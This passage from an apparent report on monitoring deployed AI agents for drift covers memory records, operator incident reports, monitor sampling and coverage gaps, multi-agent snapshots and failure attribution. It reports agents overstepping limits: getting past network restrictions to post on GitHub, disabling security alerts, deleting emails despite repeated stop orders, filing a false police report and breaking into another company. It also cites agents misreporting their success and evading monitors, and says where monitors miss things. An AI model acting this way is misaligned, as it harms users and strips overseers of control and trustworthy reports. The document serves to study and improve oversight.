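- rules on privacy and how long to keep the item
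- one of eleven operations, such as write, delete, quarantine or roll back

In this format, the bookkeeping owner's message on day 6 would be an update from a trusted source, replacing the €1,000 limit and raising the permission epoch from 1 to 2. If the agent later acted on epoch 1 permissions, the action would fail the check.

The snapshot lists deletions, rollbacks, unresolved conflicts and current permissions. A program scores it against the correct answers and doesn't rely on the system's own account of its behavior. One score covers obligations, such as recording a deletion, refusing a task whose permission has lapsed, flagging a conflict and logging a rollback. A second score covers leaks, such as revealing a deleted value. The two are kept separate because a combined score would be misleadingly high for a system that stores nothing and so can never leak.

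Ding and colleagues ran a pilot with nine fault patterns. The systems that needed a language model used a small one (Qwen2.5-7B) for reading.

| Memory system | Obligations met | Leak checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that follows the protocol's rules | 15 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| No memory | 0 of 15 | 41 of 41 |
| Stored text, with recent events, all events or search results shown to the model (three systems, same scores) | 7 of 15 | 40 of 41 |
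| Extracted facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 of 15 | 38 of 41 |
| Mem0 itself, in a local set-up | 3 of 15 | 36 of 41 |

The systems that stored plain text could usually detect deleted values, but they failed to report the current permissions, block tasks whose permissions had lapsed, flag conflicts or log rollbacks. The systems that extracted facts did worse because extraction turned structured events into loose text. Mem0 retrieved a deleted billing address and an address planted by an attacker.

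The gap persisted when Ding and colleagues changed the set-up. Four models of up to 8 billion parameters each met either 4 or 7 of the 15 obligations when they could see every event, and repeated runs with some randomness met 6 to 8. On events recorded from working copies of everyday apps, the reference program met all 7 obligations and the other systems met 3 to 6.

The reference program was built to follow the rules, so its perfect score is expected. The pilot doesn't show whether a much larger model could work out the missing information from the text. Ding and colleagues didn't run the most informative comparison, which would add permission epochs, a deletion list and trust labels to a fact-extracting system and repeat the test. Without it, it's unclear whether extraction itself is the problem or whether these systems only lack a few fields. AOEP checks that a system logs a rollback but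 doesn't measure how long recovery takes or what resources it requires.

### A second model that keeps the record

Even an accurate record can fail to influence the agent when it matters. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "behavioral state decay". An agent notices a requirement but later violates it while fixing something else, even though the requirement may still be in its context. As a remedy, they developed a second model at Meta AI that works alongside the agent's own.

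In the main experiments, this memory agent ran at every step. It read the task, the last eight messages and a structured memory bank. It updated the bank using a fixed set of operations, then either sent the working agent a short reminder or sent nothing. The bank held stable facts, a record of what the working agent had tried, and a private list of progress and risks that the working agent never saw.

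In one customer-service test, a user claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but a tool had shown that he was a regular member. The agent working alone paid him compensation based on his claim. When the memory agent was running, it reminded the first agent to rely on the verified record.

All of the tests below used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. The model has since received several updates (The Decoder, *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*).

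| Test | Working agent | Tasks solved alone | With the memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 command-line tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench, 278 customer-service tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Opus gained two tasks on Terminal-Bench, which could be chance. Sonnet's gains are larger, but the memory bank may not have caused them, because Sonnet was also getting advice from a stronger model. To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues removed parts of the system and repeated the customer-service test with Sonnet.

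| Version | All 278 tasks | Average of the three domains |
|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Full system | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Whole bank shown at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Reminder at every step, no silence | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Reminders without a bank | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 62.1% |

The full system solved about one more task overall than the version without a bank. It did much better on airline tasks (78.0% against 62.0%) but worse on telecom tasks (57.9% against 66.7%). Wu and colleagues reasonably prefer the full system because it improved results in all three domains. But much of the gain may have come from the stronger model's comments rather than the record.

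Each run of the memory agent adds the cost of a call to a frontier model. On τ²-Bench, Opus alone scored higher than Sonnet with Opus as its memory agent, so an operator who can afford Opus at every step might do better to use it alone. A cheaper memory model could reduce the cost, but Qwen3.5-27B made the working agent slightly worse until Wu and colleagues trained the model for the role. After training, it raised another agent's score on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks.

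A monitor could also read the memory bank as a short account of the task, including the private list of risks. But these experiments measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether the bank was accurate.

### Does the record drive the agent?

The main objection to explicit records is that one can be complete and correct without being what drives the model's behaviour. Chu's medication lists provide an example. When a new document changed the strength of a drug, both models included the new value for all 13 patients in the development set if they reread the records. With rebuilt or repaired notes, they did so for only 8 or 9. In every miss, the new value was in the notes that the model had in front of it. An auditor who checked only the notes would have found nothing wrong. (Most of the missing drugs had also been missing before the change, and a larger follow-up didn't find a significant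 difference between the methods.)

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested this more broadly, with 13 models in nine environments. The researchers altered the stored experience given to agents and checked whether their decisions changed. Agents consistently relied on raw records of past tasks but often ignored or misread condensed versions, even when those were the only experience they were given. This is a problem for monitoring because a short summary is much easier for a person to check than a raw log. In some tasks, ignoring the summary was harmless because the model already knew enough without it.

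The experiment also shows that an operator can answer the objection by changing the record and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. Chen's test did this by restoring rules to the summary, and GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule once it was back. So agents do follow some summaries, but an operator has to find out which ones they follow.

When the bookkeeping firm compares copies of its agent with and without the merged note, it should add a third copy that keeps the merged note but has an unrelated note changed, to check whether just any edit affects the agent. Suppose each copy receives the same €2,600 invoice 20 times, and the agent asks the owner 2 times with the merged note, 17 times without it and 3 times with the unrelated change. The merged note clearly matters for invoices like this one.

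This test shows whether a recorded item has an effect, but not whether the record leaves something out. To test for omissions, the firm could start a new agent from the record alone and give it the same invoices as a copy of the running agent. If the running agent pays and the new one asks, something outside the record caused the difference. Both tests cover only the situations the firm tries, and the firm would have to repeat them after changing the model, because another model may respond differently to the same notes.

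### Privacy, storage and delay

A complete record includes information that people may want deleted. Ding and colleagues point out that if a log must never be altered, nothing can be deleted from it on request without breaking that rule. Copies of a deleted fact can also remain in summaries, search indexes and saved prompts. Recording provenance helps to find these copies, but it requires keeping more information about the person. Users may also not know which deletions to request. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the software had created without the user's authorisation.

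Springdrift's logs took up 41.3 megabytes over 19 active days, which would come to less than a gigabyte a year at the same rate. Searching a growing log is harder than storing it, and by default Springdrift loads only the last 30 days into its fast index. Brady hasn't tested how well the system works with years of entries.

Checking every memory before saving it slows the agent down. Lam and colleagues suggest saving updates immediately and checking them in the background, but then the agent can act on a bad note before the check is finished. The bookkeeping firm could decide when to check each note based on what it allows the agent to do. The agent can save a supplier's new phone number immediately and have it checked later, but an instruction to stop consulting the owner should pass a check before the agent makes another payment.

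## Reports from deployed agents and their operators

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the fault and knew the right answer. Operators of deployed agents come across faults that nobody planned, which makes their reports valuable. But they choose which faults to publish, and they seldom give the numbers needed to estimate how common those faults are.

### A model that worked for hours

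The most detailed account by a developer is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused access after the model did things that the company's existing tests hadn't revealed.

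In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then posted its results on GitHub. It's hard to call this goal drift, because the model had two conflicting instructions and there's no sign in the account that it first meant to follow OpenAI's and later changed course.

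In another case, each step looked acceptable, but together the steps led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's controls had mostly judged actions one at a time. A monitor that read the steps together would have had ample evidence of the problem, because the model's reasoning and its comments to the user openly described what it was doing.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

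OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. It reports that the model stayed aligned for longer after being trained to remember them. This fits the experiments on compaction and goal drift, but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't explain whether the instructions had dropped out of the context or were still there and had less effect. The difference matters to other operators because they can pin a missing rule in the context themselves, but a model that doesn't follow a rule still in its context may need training that only its developer can provide.

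To test the new monitor, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI doesn't report how many actions the monitor caught or missed, or how often the monitor stopped a harmless run. Even a perfect score on a small set would leave the true miss rate quite uncertain. For example, if the monitor had caught all 20 of 20 serious actions, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

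In a replay of this kind, the model chooses its actions afresh, and OpenAI notes that chance and flaws in the rebuilt environment may lead it to act differently than in the original run. If a replay raises no alarm, the monitor may have missed a fault, or the model may have behaved well this time. OpenAI doesn't state whether it replayed the original model or the retrained one, which might have given the monitor fewer faults to catch.

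The severity ratings also warrant some caution. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but that statement can cover only the work it was monitoring. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology site, reports that in the same month OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the article, the incident began in evaluations where the monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running.

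### Coverage and alarms at three companies

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a larger system. Activation probes screen the traffic, a model reviews what they flag, and an agent investigates the cases that still seem suspicious. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the model also reviews a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag, so OpenAI may find faults the probes miss.

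Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up context (compaction). Compaction is a sensible time to check, but the reviewer can detect that a rule was lost only by comparing the summary with the old text. A turn can last for hours, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

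OpenAI's monitoring system now covers all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But in Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Héctor Pizarro reports that alerts outside frontier training reach OpenAI's human responders only in working hours, and that the company has turned those alerts off for internal Codex traffic.

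METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they reported.

The best evidence that the system works comes from September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Slow drift, however, involves no distinct event like this for a monitor to react to.

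Anthropic monitors internal use of its models by having weaker models review the transcripts afterwards. According to Diario TI, Anthropic says in its August 2026 risk report that most high-risk use takes place where these monitors can read it, but gives no percentage. For some traffic, it reviewed only a 0.2% sample, and that traffic included incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. At that rate, a fault would have to occur in about 350 transcripts to have an even chance of appearing in the sample.

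Operators can also take weeks to discover an incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it on 28 September, ten weeks later. METR reviewed the August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards.

METR also found that, in one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning may have led the monitor to accept the actions. This is a single incident, but it suggests that operators should test a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

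Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that treats agents as possible insider threats. A prototype reviewed about a million tasks performed by coding agents. The company said most flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent. Pizarro found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example of such a misunderstanding. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. The bookkeeping agent made the same kind of mistake when it read approval of one Hallam invoice as approval of them all. A monitor that searches for sabotage could easily miss either mistake.

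### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that runs agents on a user's own computer. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed.

Screenshots on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog show that between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she had to run to the computer to stop it.

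Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the agents deleted Yue's entire inbox. The OECD's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose text is AI-generated, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Chen's experiments make this plausible, but an investigator would need the compaction summary, or a rerun with the instruction restored, to confirm it.

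The loss of an earlier instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's messages telling it to stop, since she sent them after it had begun deleting. Perhaps a command was already running and the agent hadn't yet read them. Another user suggested that Yue had given the agent standing instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her reply that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something. She added that this was the part she hadn't worked out.

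Before this, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. If Yue is right about the cause, the test inbox never filled the context enough to trigger compaction, so testing there for longer would not have revealed the fault. This one case shows that such a test can mislead, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents delete things they shouldn't.

### What consumer assistants store

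Yue could at least open and edit her agent's instruction files. Users of commercial assistants often know less about what their assistants have stored.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memories that Ding and colleagues cite. They recruited 80 people who had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it for research. Each memory came with the message that had triggered it. A program searched those messages for phrases such as "remember" or "note that" and found an explicit request to remember something in only 4%. The program may have missed some requests in other languages, because the paper's listed phrases are English and nearly two-thirds of the participants lived in Europe.

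About 28% of the memories held personal data, and 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy is not to save such details unless the user asks. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human reviewers 74% of the time on average.

Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. This is reassuring about whether assistants invent facts, but less so about how they will use true ones. The note "Hallam approved, no need to ask" would probably pass as grounded, since the owner did approve a Hallam invoice.

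Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited five assistants from the outside: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people with unusual personal details, chatted with each assistant as those people, and later questioned it to see what it had kept. Because the details were unusual, an assistant was unlikely to guess them. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

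The memory that users could inspect contained, on average, about 20% fewer personal details than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five assistants still revealed some details. When pasted text contained a phrase such as "remember", as a forwarded email might, Copilot stored 25% more details and Claude 15% more.

Asking an assistant what it knows can reveal some of what it kept but can't rule out more, so the real gap could be larger. The percentages also come from only two invented users and may not apply to other people. The main result for monitoring is that a commercial assistant's memory page is an incomplete record of its persistent state. Operators who find no faulty note there can't conclude that none exists, and if they delete one, they should test whether the assistant still acts on it.

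### Official guidance and the cost of logs

The US standards agency NIST asked practitioners what makes deployed AI hard to monitor. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, began with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. They then extended the reading to 87 papers, with a cutoff in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. (The paper gives a total of over 250 participants, but the attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.)

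Their list of barriers includes drift, but mostly in the sense of changing input data or declining performance. One participant asked how to detect "when a model becomes stale". An agent can pursue the wrong objective while performing as well as ever, so checks for changing data or declining performance could miss it.

Participants also reported trouble with logs scattered across several systems. According to one paper in the review, nobody can record the state of all agents at the same instant, because messages between them take time. An operator might therefore keep every log and still be unable to reconstruct what each agent knew at a given moment. According to the review, an agent may also produce different results when it repeats a task, its surroundings can change, and long tasks are expensive to monitor.

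Workshops of this kind show that practitioners encounter these problems, but not which problem is most common, because the number of remarks on a subject depends on who attended and what the moderators asked. The material also predates the agents of 2026.

The Australian Government's technical standard for AI goes further and requires agencies to monitor individual agents continuously. This monitoring may include watching for goal drift, checking memory for outdated or poisoned entries, and tracking changes in constraints and authorisations. If an agency didn't track those changes, it couldn't tell whether an agent had drifted or was following a new instruction. But goal drift is only an example of what agencies may monitor, and the guidance sets no measure or threshold for it, so two agencies could run very different checks and both comply.

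This monitoring costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that a bank whose agents sign up new clients, for example, couldn't practically log every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and that much of the data belongs to other companies that don't share it. Automatic checks need computing power, and people who know the business must review the alarms. In cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, 71% report burnout.

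They propose monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily and logging less detail. They point out that Anthropic reduced the extra computation one safeguard required from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full analysis only on what that check flagged. They also note that network engineers may log one data packet in a thousand.

Sampling works for faults that recur often, but it would almost certainly have missed the one exchange on day 4 that led the bookkeeping agent astray. To catch slow drift, an operator would do better to record every change to the agent's instructions, memory and permissions, since these changes are few, and to sample the routine steps. Storage alone needn't cost much for a single agent (Springdrift's logs were small), but a bank with thousands of agents would have to store, combine and search far more data.

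Firms also have to update an agent's risk level as the agent changes. A firm that kept the level of monitoring it set on day 1 would have been monitoring the bookkeeping agent too lightly once the agent no longer needed the owner's confirmation.

### From reports to a rate

None of these reports gives the share of working agents that drift. The closest figures come from the research organisation Transluce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. These are rates of bad behaviour, which may or may not involve drift, because an agent that exaggerates its success in the first hour may not have moved away from its objective. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so agents that handle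 email or invoices could behave quite differently.

Even for a well-defined behaviour, the share of sessions that a monitor flags isn't the share in which the behaviour occurred. Let q be the share of sessions flagged, d the share of drifted sessions that the monitor flags, and f the share of sound sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of drifted sessions is then

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a monitor flags 2% of sessions. The table shows how much the answer depends on the monitor's error rates. The numbers are invented.

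| Drifted sessions flagged (d) | Sound sessions flagged (f) | Sessions that actually drifted (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 1% | 5.3% |

OpenAI's reports on its internal monitors don't give d or f for drift. The company also says its observations may not carry over to other settings, because its staff use agents for research, their tasks change from month to month, and a safeguard that blocks an action hides what the agent would have done next. To compare models more fairly, OpenAI has different models continue from the same real conversations, while another model simulates the tool outputs. However, a model may detect that the outputs are simulated and behave differently.

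A survey of drift would have to follow the same agents for weeks, because an agent that drifts on day 20 looks sound in a session from day 5. It would need a record of every change users made to the task, and reviewers to check a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. Its designers would also have to decide what to count, since the bookkeeping agent could count as one drifted agent out of one, or as one unauthorised payment out of the 41 in its log on day 30.

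## Monitoring many agents at once

Suppose the bookkeeping firm adds four more agents, for orders, stock, customers' mail and tax. If each of the five can be in ten relevant states, the group can be in 100,000 (10⁵) joint states. Ten is a low number for an agent with a memory store, and ten agents with ten states each would have ten billion joint states. A tester could cover the five agents' states separately in 50 cases, but would miss faults that occur only when certain states combine. For example, the bookkeeper may assume that the stock agent has checked a delivery while the stock agent leaves the check to the bookkeeper.

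The order of events adds more possibilities. Three agents that take four steps each can interleave in

12! / (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650

orders. The 12! counts every arrangement of the twelve steps, and each division by 4! removes the arrangements that put one agent's own steps out of sequence. The order can decide the outcome. If the orders agent cancels a purchase just before the bookkeeper looks it up, the firm keeps its money. If it cancels a minute later, the firm has paid for goods it no longer wants, although both agents took the same kinds of action.

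False alarms grow only in proportion to the number of actions, but they soon become too many for people to review. If 1,000 agents each take 500 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 500 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these take about 42 hours to review, a day's work for five or six people. Reducing them to five a day requires a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. To show that a monitor is this good, an operator would need about 300,000 sound actions without a false alarm, by the same formula that requires 299 sound runs for a rate of 1%. The agents produce that many in about 14 hours, but someone has to verify that those actions were sound.

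### When agents are independent

Independence makes the first two problems much smaller. If the firm's five agents share no memory, messages, files or outside influences, the probability of a joint state is the product of five separate probabilities:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅) = P(s₁) × P(s₂) × P(s₃) × P(s₄) × P(s₅)

A monitor then needs 45 numbers, nine for each agent, instead of 99,999. (The tenth probability for each agent follows from the other nine.)

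Three agents that take four steps each can interleave those steps in 34,650 orders. The order of two steps doesn't matter, though, if neither affects anything the other uses. If only one of each agent's steps touches a shared file, 3! = 6 orders could matter, and if two of them do, 90 orders could matter.

The daily number of false alarms varies less when the alarms are independent, although the average stays the same. With independent alarms, about 95% of days have between 456 and 544, so a day with 700 suggests that something has changed. But agents in one firm usually share a model and a harness, and one oddly formatted file can confuse many of them at once. If false alarms come in batches of 50, the usual range is roughly 200 to 800, and a day with 700 is weak evidence of a change.

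A shared cause can also help the monitor by letting it combine evidence from several agents. If each action is only weak evidence of a faulty note, and the monitor would need 73 actions from one agent to be convincing, one action from each of 73 agents with the same note could be enough, provided that the actions had no other common cause. The monitor also needs information that the agents share the note, which their separate action logs cannot provide.

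### Copies that show an impossible state

To examine a group of agents, a monitor needs their states from a single moment, but it can rarely copy them all at once. Suppose the owner gives two agents a shared budget of €5,000, with €3,000 held by the bookkeeper and €2,000 by the buyer. The bookkeeper then transfers €1,000 to the buyer by message, and the monitor copies each agent's state around that time.

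| When the monitor copies the states | Bookkeeper | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both before the transfer | €3,000 | €2,000 | €5,000 |
| Bookkeeper before sending, buyer after receiving | €3,000 | €3,000 | €6,000 |
| Bookkeeper after sending, buyer before receiving | €2,000 | €2,000 | €4,000 |

The agents never held €6,000 between them. The €6,000 picture shows a message as received when the bookkeeper hasn't yet sent it, so a monitor that checks the budget would raise a false alarm. The €4,000 picture is incomplete, because the missing €1,000 is in the message. With permissions instead of money, the error in the €6,000 picture could show two agents holding an approval that only one held at a time.

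The firm could pause both agents and copy them, but this would stop their work, and the firm would still have to save the message in transit. In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published an algorithm that avoids the pause. It assumes that every message arrives, and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. A special message, called a marker, separates what an agent sent before the snapshot from what it sent afterwards.

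Suppose the bookkeeper has just sent the €1,000, so it holds €2,000 and the message is in transit. The algorithm then works like this:

1. The buyer starts the snapshot. It saves its own state (€2,000), sends a marker to the bookkeeper, and begins saving every message that arrives from the bookkeeper.
2. The €1,000 arrives. The buyer adds it to its budget and carries on working, but also saves the message as part of the snapshot.
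3. The marker reaches the bookkeeper, which saves its own state (€2,000). It records that no messages were in transit from the buyer, and sends a marker back before sending anything else.
4. That marker reaches the buyer, which stops saving messages. Because messages arrive in order, the buyer already has everything the bookkeeper sent before saving its state.

The snapshot contains €2,000, €2,000 and a message worth €1,000, so the total is right. In a larger group, each agent saves its state and sends out markers when the first marker reaches it. It then saves the messages from each of the other agents until that agent's marker arrives.

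Even this snapshot can show a combination that never existed at any one instant. Suppose the buyer spends €300 after saving its state, and the bookkeeper then spends €500 before the marker reaches it. The snapshot includes the second purchase but not the first. The algorithm guarantees only that the group could have passed through the state shown in the snapshot. That holds here because neither purchase affected the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order.

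The snapshot is enough to detect conditions that stay true once they become true. If it shows that two agents are each waiting for the other to act, and nothing else will release them, they will still be stuck when the snapshot is complete. But it can miss a condition that lasts ten seconds, such as two agents using the same approval.

For AI agents, the harness could send the markers without involving the model. A shared memory store would count as another participant with its own state. The harder requirement is giving the harness a complete list of the channels the agents use, because the snapshot would omit any message sent through another service.

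### Snapshots for AI agents

In *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (2025), Biswas proposed a snapshot method for groups of AI agents. Besides message delays and changing surroundings, Biswas gives two reasons why such groups are hard to monitor. First, nobody can see the whole run, partly because the agents come from different providers and their internal workings are private. Second, an agent may bring in others during the task, so the operator doesn't know in advance which agents to monitor.

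In this design, each agent has a log manager that records its messages and status changes. An agent may be waiting, executing, suspended, cancelling, cancelled, finished, or undoing finished work. To take a snapshot, the collector reads the log of the agent at the top of the group, then the logs of the agents it called, then the logs of the agents those called, and so on. If the agents' clocks may differ by two seconds, a snapshot for noon uses the first log up to noon and the logs of the agents below up to two seconds past noon.

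Biswas distinguishes four kinds of question.

| Kind | Example | Can a snapshot answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Has the buyer finished? | Yes, or someone can ask the buyer's provider |
| Composite | Have the buyer and the bookkeeper both finished? | Yes, if the condition stays true once it is true |
| Historical | How many times has the buyer paused? | Yes, up to a time in the past |
| Relationship | What was the bookkeeper doing when the buyer paused? | Only if a snapshot happens to capture that moment |

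To investigate drift, an investigator often needs to know what information an agent had at a particular moment, such as what a shared note contained when a bookkeeping agent read it. A snapshot taken an hour later may not show this. Full logs are more useful because they record every change of status. A reader can usually put two events in order if the time between them is greater than the error in the clocks.

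The larger limitation is that the logs don't record changes to an agent's memory or permissions, which the log managers would need to detect drift. The bookkeeping agent was "executing" whenever it worked on day 1, day 10 or day 30, so its status would not show that its notes were faulty. Biswas reports no test of the design, so the overhead of collecting these logs from a large group of agents is unknown.

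### Which agent, and which step?

After a group of agents fails at a task, an operator wants to know which agent went wrong and when. Researchers call finding this out failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests it on Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Most of the runs came from teams that an algorithm had assembled for a particular question, and these had at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and had up to 130 steps.

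A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for failure and 0 for success, let τ be the original run, and let τ′ be the run with that step corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and applying this definition. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion.

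Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It was best at finding the agent at fault when it read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It was best at finding the step where the mistake occurred when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, but it was right only 14.2% of the time on average, compared with about 12% for random guessing. For the longest logs, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

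Finding the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step, because an agent usually acts several times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can name the right agent on the basis of the wrong action. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often. That could help an operator decide which agent to improve, even though the verdict on any single run is unreliable.

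Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps use information from which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their causes and effects, and chooses the decisive one. In one example, a browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, and another agent left a film out of a comparison at step 16. The error became visible at step 19, when the system gave the wrong count. The map led from there back through step 16 to the table. Because the table was correct, the method identified step 16 as the decisive one, as the experts had.

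The table gives results with GLM-5.2 for the newer tests. Who&When Pro is a later benchmark with inserted errors. The first two rows average the scores for the two kinds of system, and the other rows pool the runs. Small differences between the GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 rows therefore mean little.

| Test | Model and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
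| Who&When | GPT-4o, one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2, whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | GLM-5.2, whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | GLM-5.2, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

With two other models, DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% and 50.0% of the Who&When runs. These results come from DeFA's developers. DeFA's advantage also shrinks when an approximate answer is enough. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log at once came within three steps of the mistake in 72.8% of runs, compared with 69.0% for DeFA. An investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may not need DeFA.

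The higher scores on Who&When Pro need some caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gives firmer evidence of the cause than an expert's reading, but inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, for one of the benchmark's agents, the faulty step was almost always the last one with any written reasoning, and a rule that picked that step was right 99.7% of the time. Deng and colleagues' step scores include runs by that agent, though this doesn't show that their models used the clue. For another set of tests, *BLADE* (2026) removed information from the benchmark's files that revealed where the errors were.

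Experts also agree less about longer runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled the critical step in each of 486 failures. Their agreement was 0.91 (1 is perfect) for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120. The coding runs were also more technical, so length may not explain all of the difference. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations, and that tests that accept only one underrate the models.

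The payment to Orme supports that argument. The bookkeeping agent's error survived in several places, so correcting it in only one might not have stopped the payment. In that case, no single mistake would have been decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by also adjusting the later steps, but then they attribute the failure to the first mistake even if correcting it alone would have changed nothing.

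These tests also leave out much of what makes a group hard to monitor. In Who&When, only one agent acts at a time, so the order of events is always clear. The judge is also told that the run failed, so the test sets no limit on false alarms, a point *CatchBench* (2026) makes about Who&When Pro. A drifting group, by contrast, may finish all its tasks and give no sign that anyone should look for a mistake.

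A step that looks wrong in a shared log may have been reasonable given what the agent could read. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), includes the context each agent saw at every step. With that context, an investigator can tell whether an agent misread an accurate summary or correctly followed a false one.

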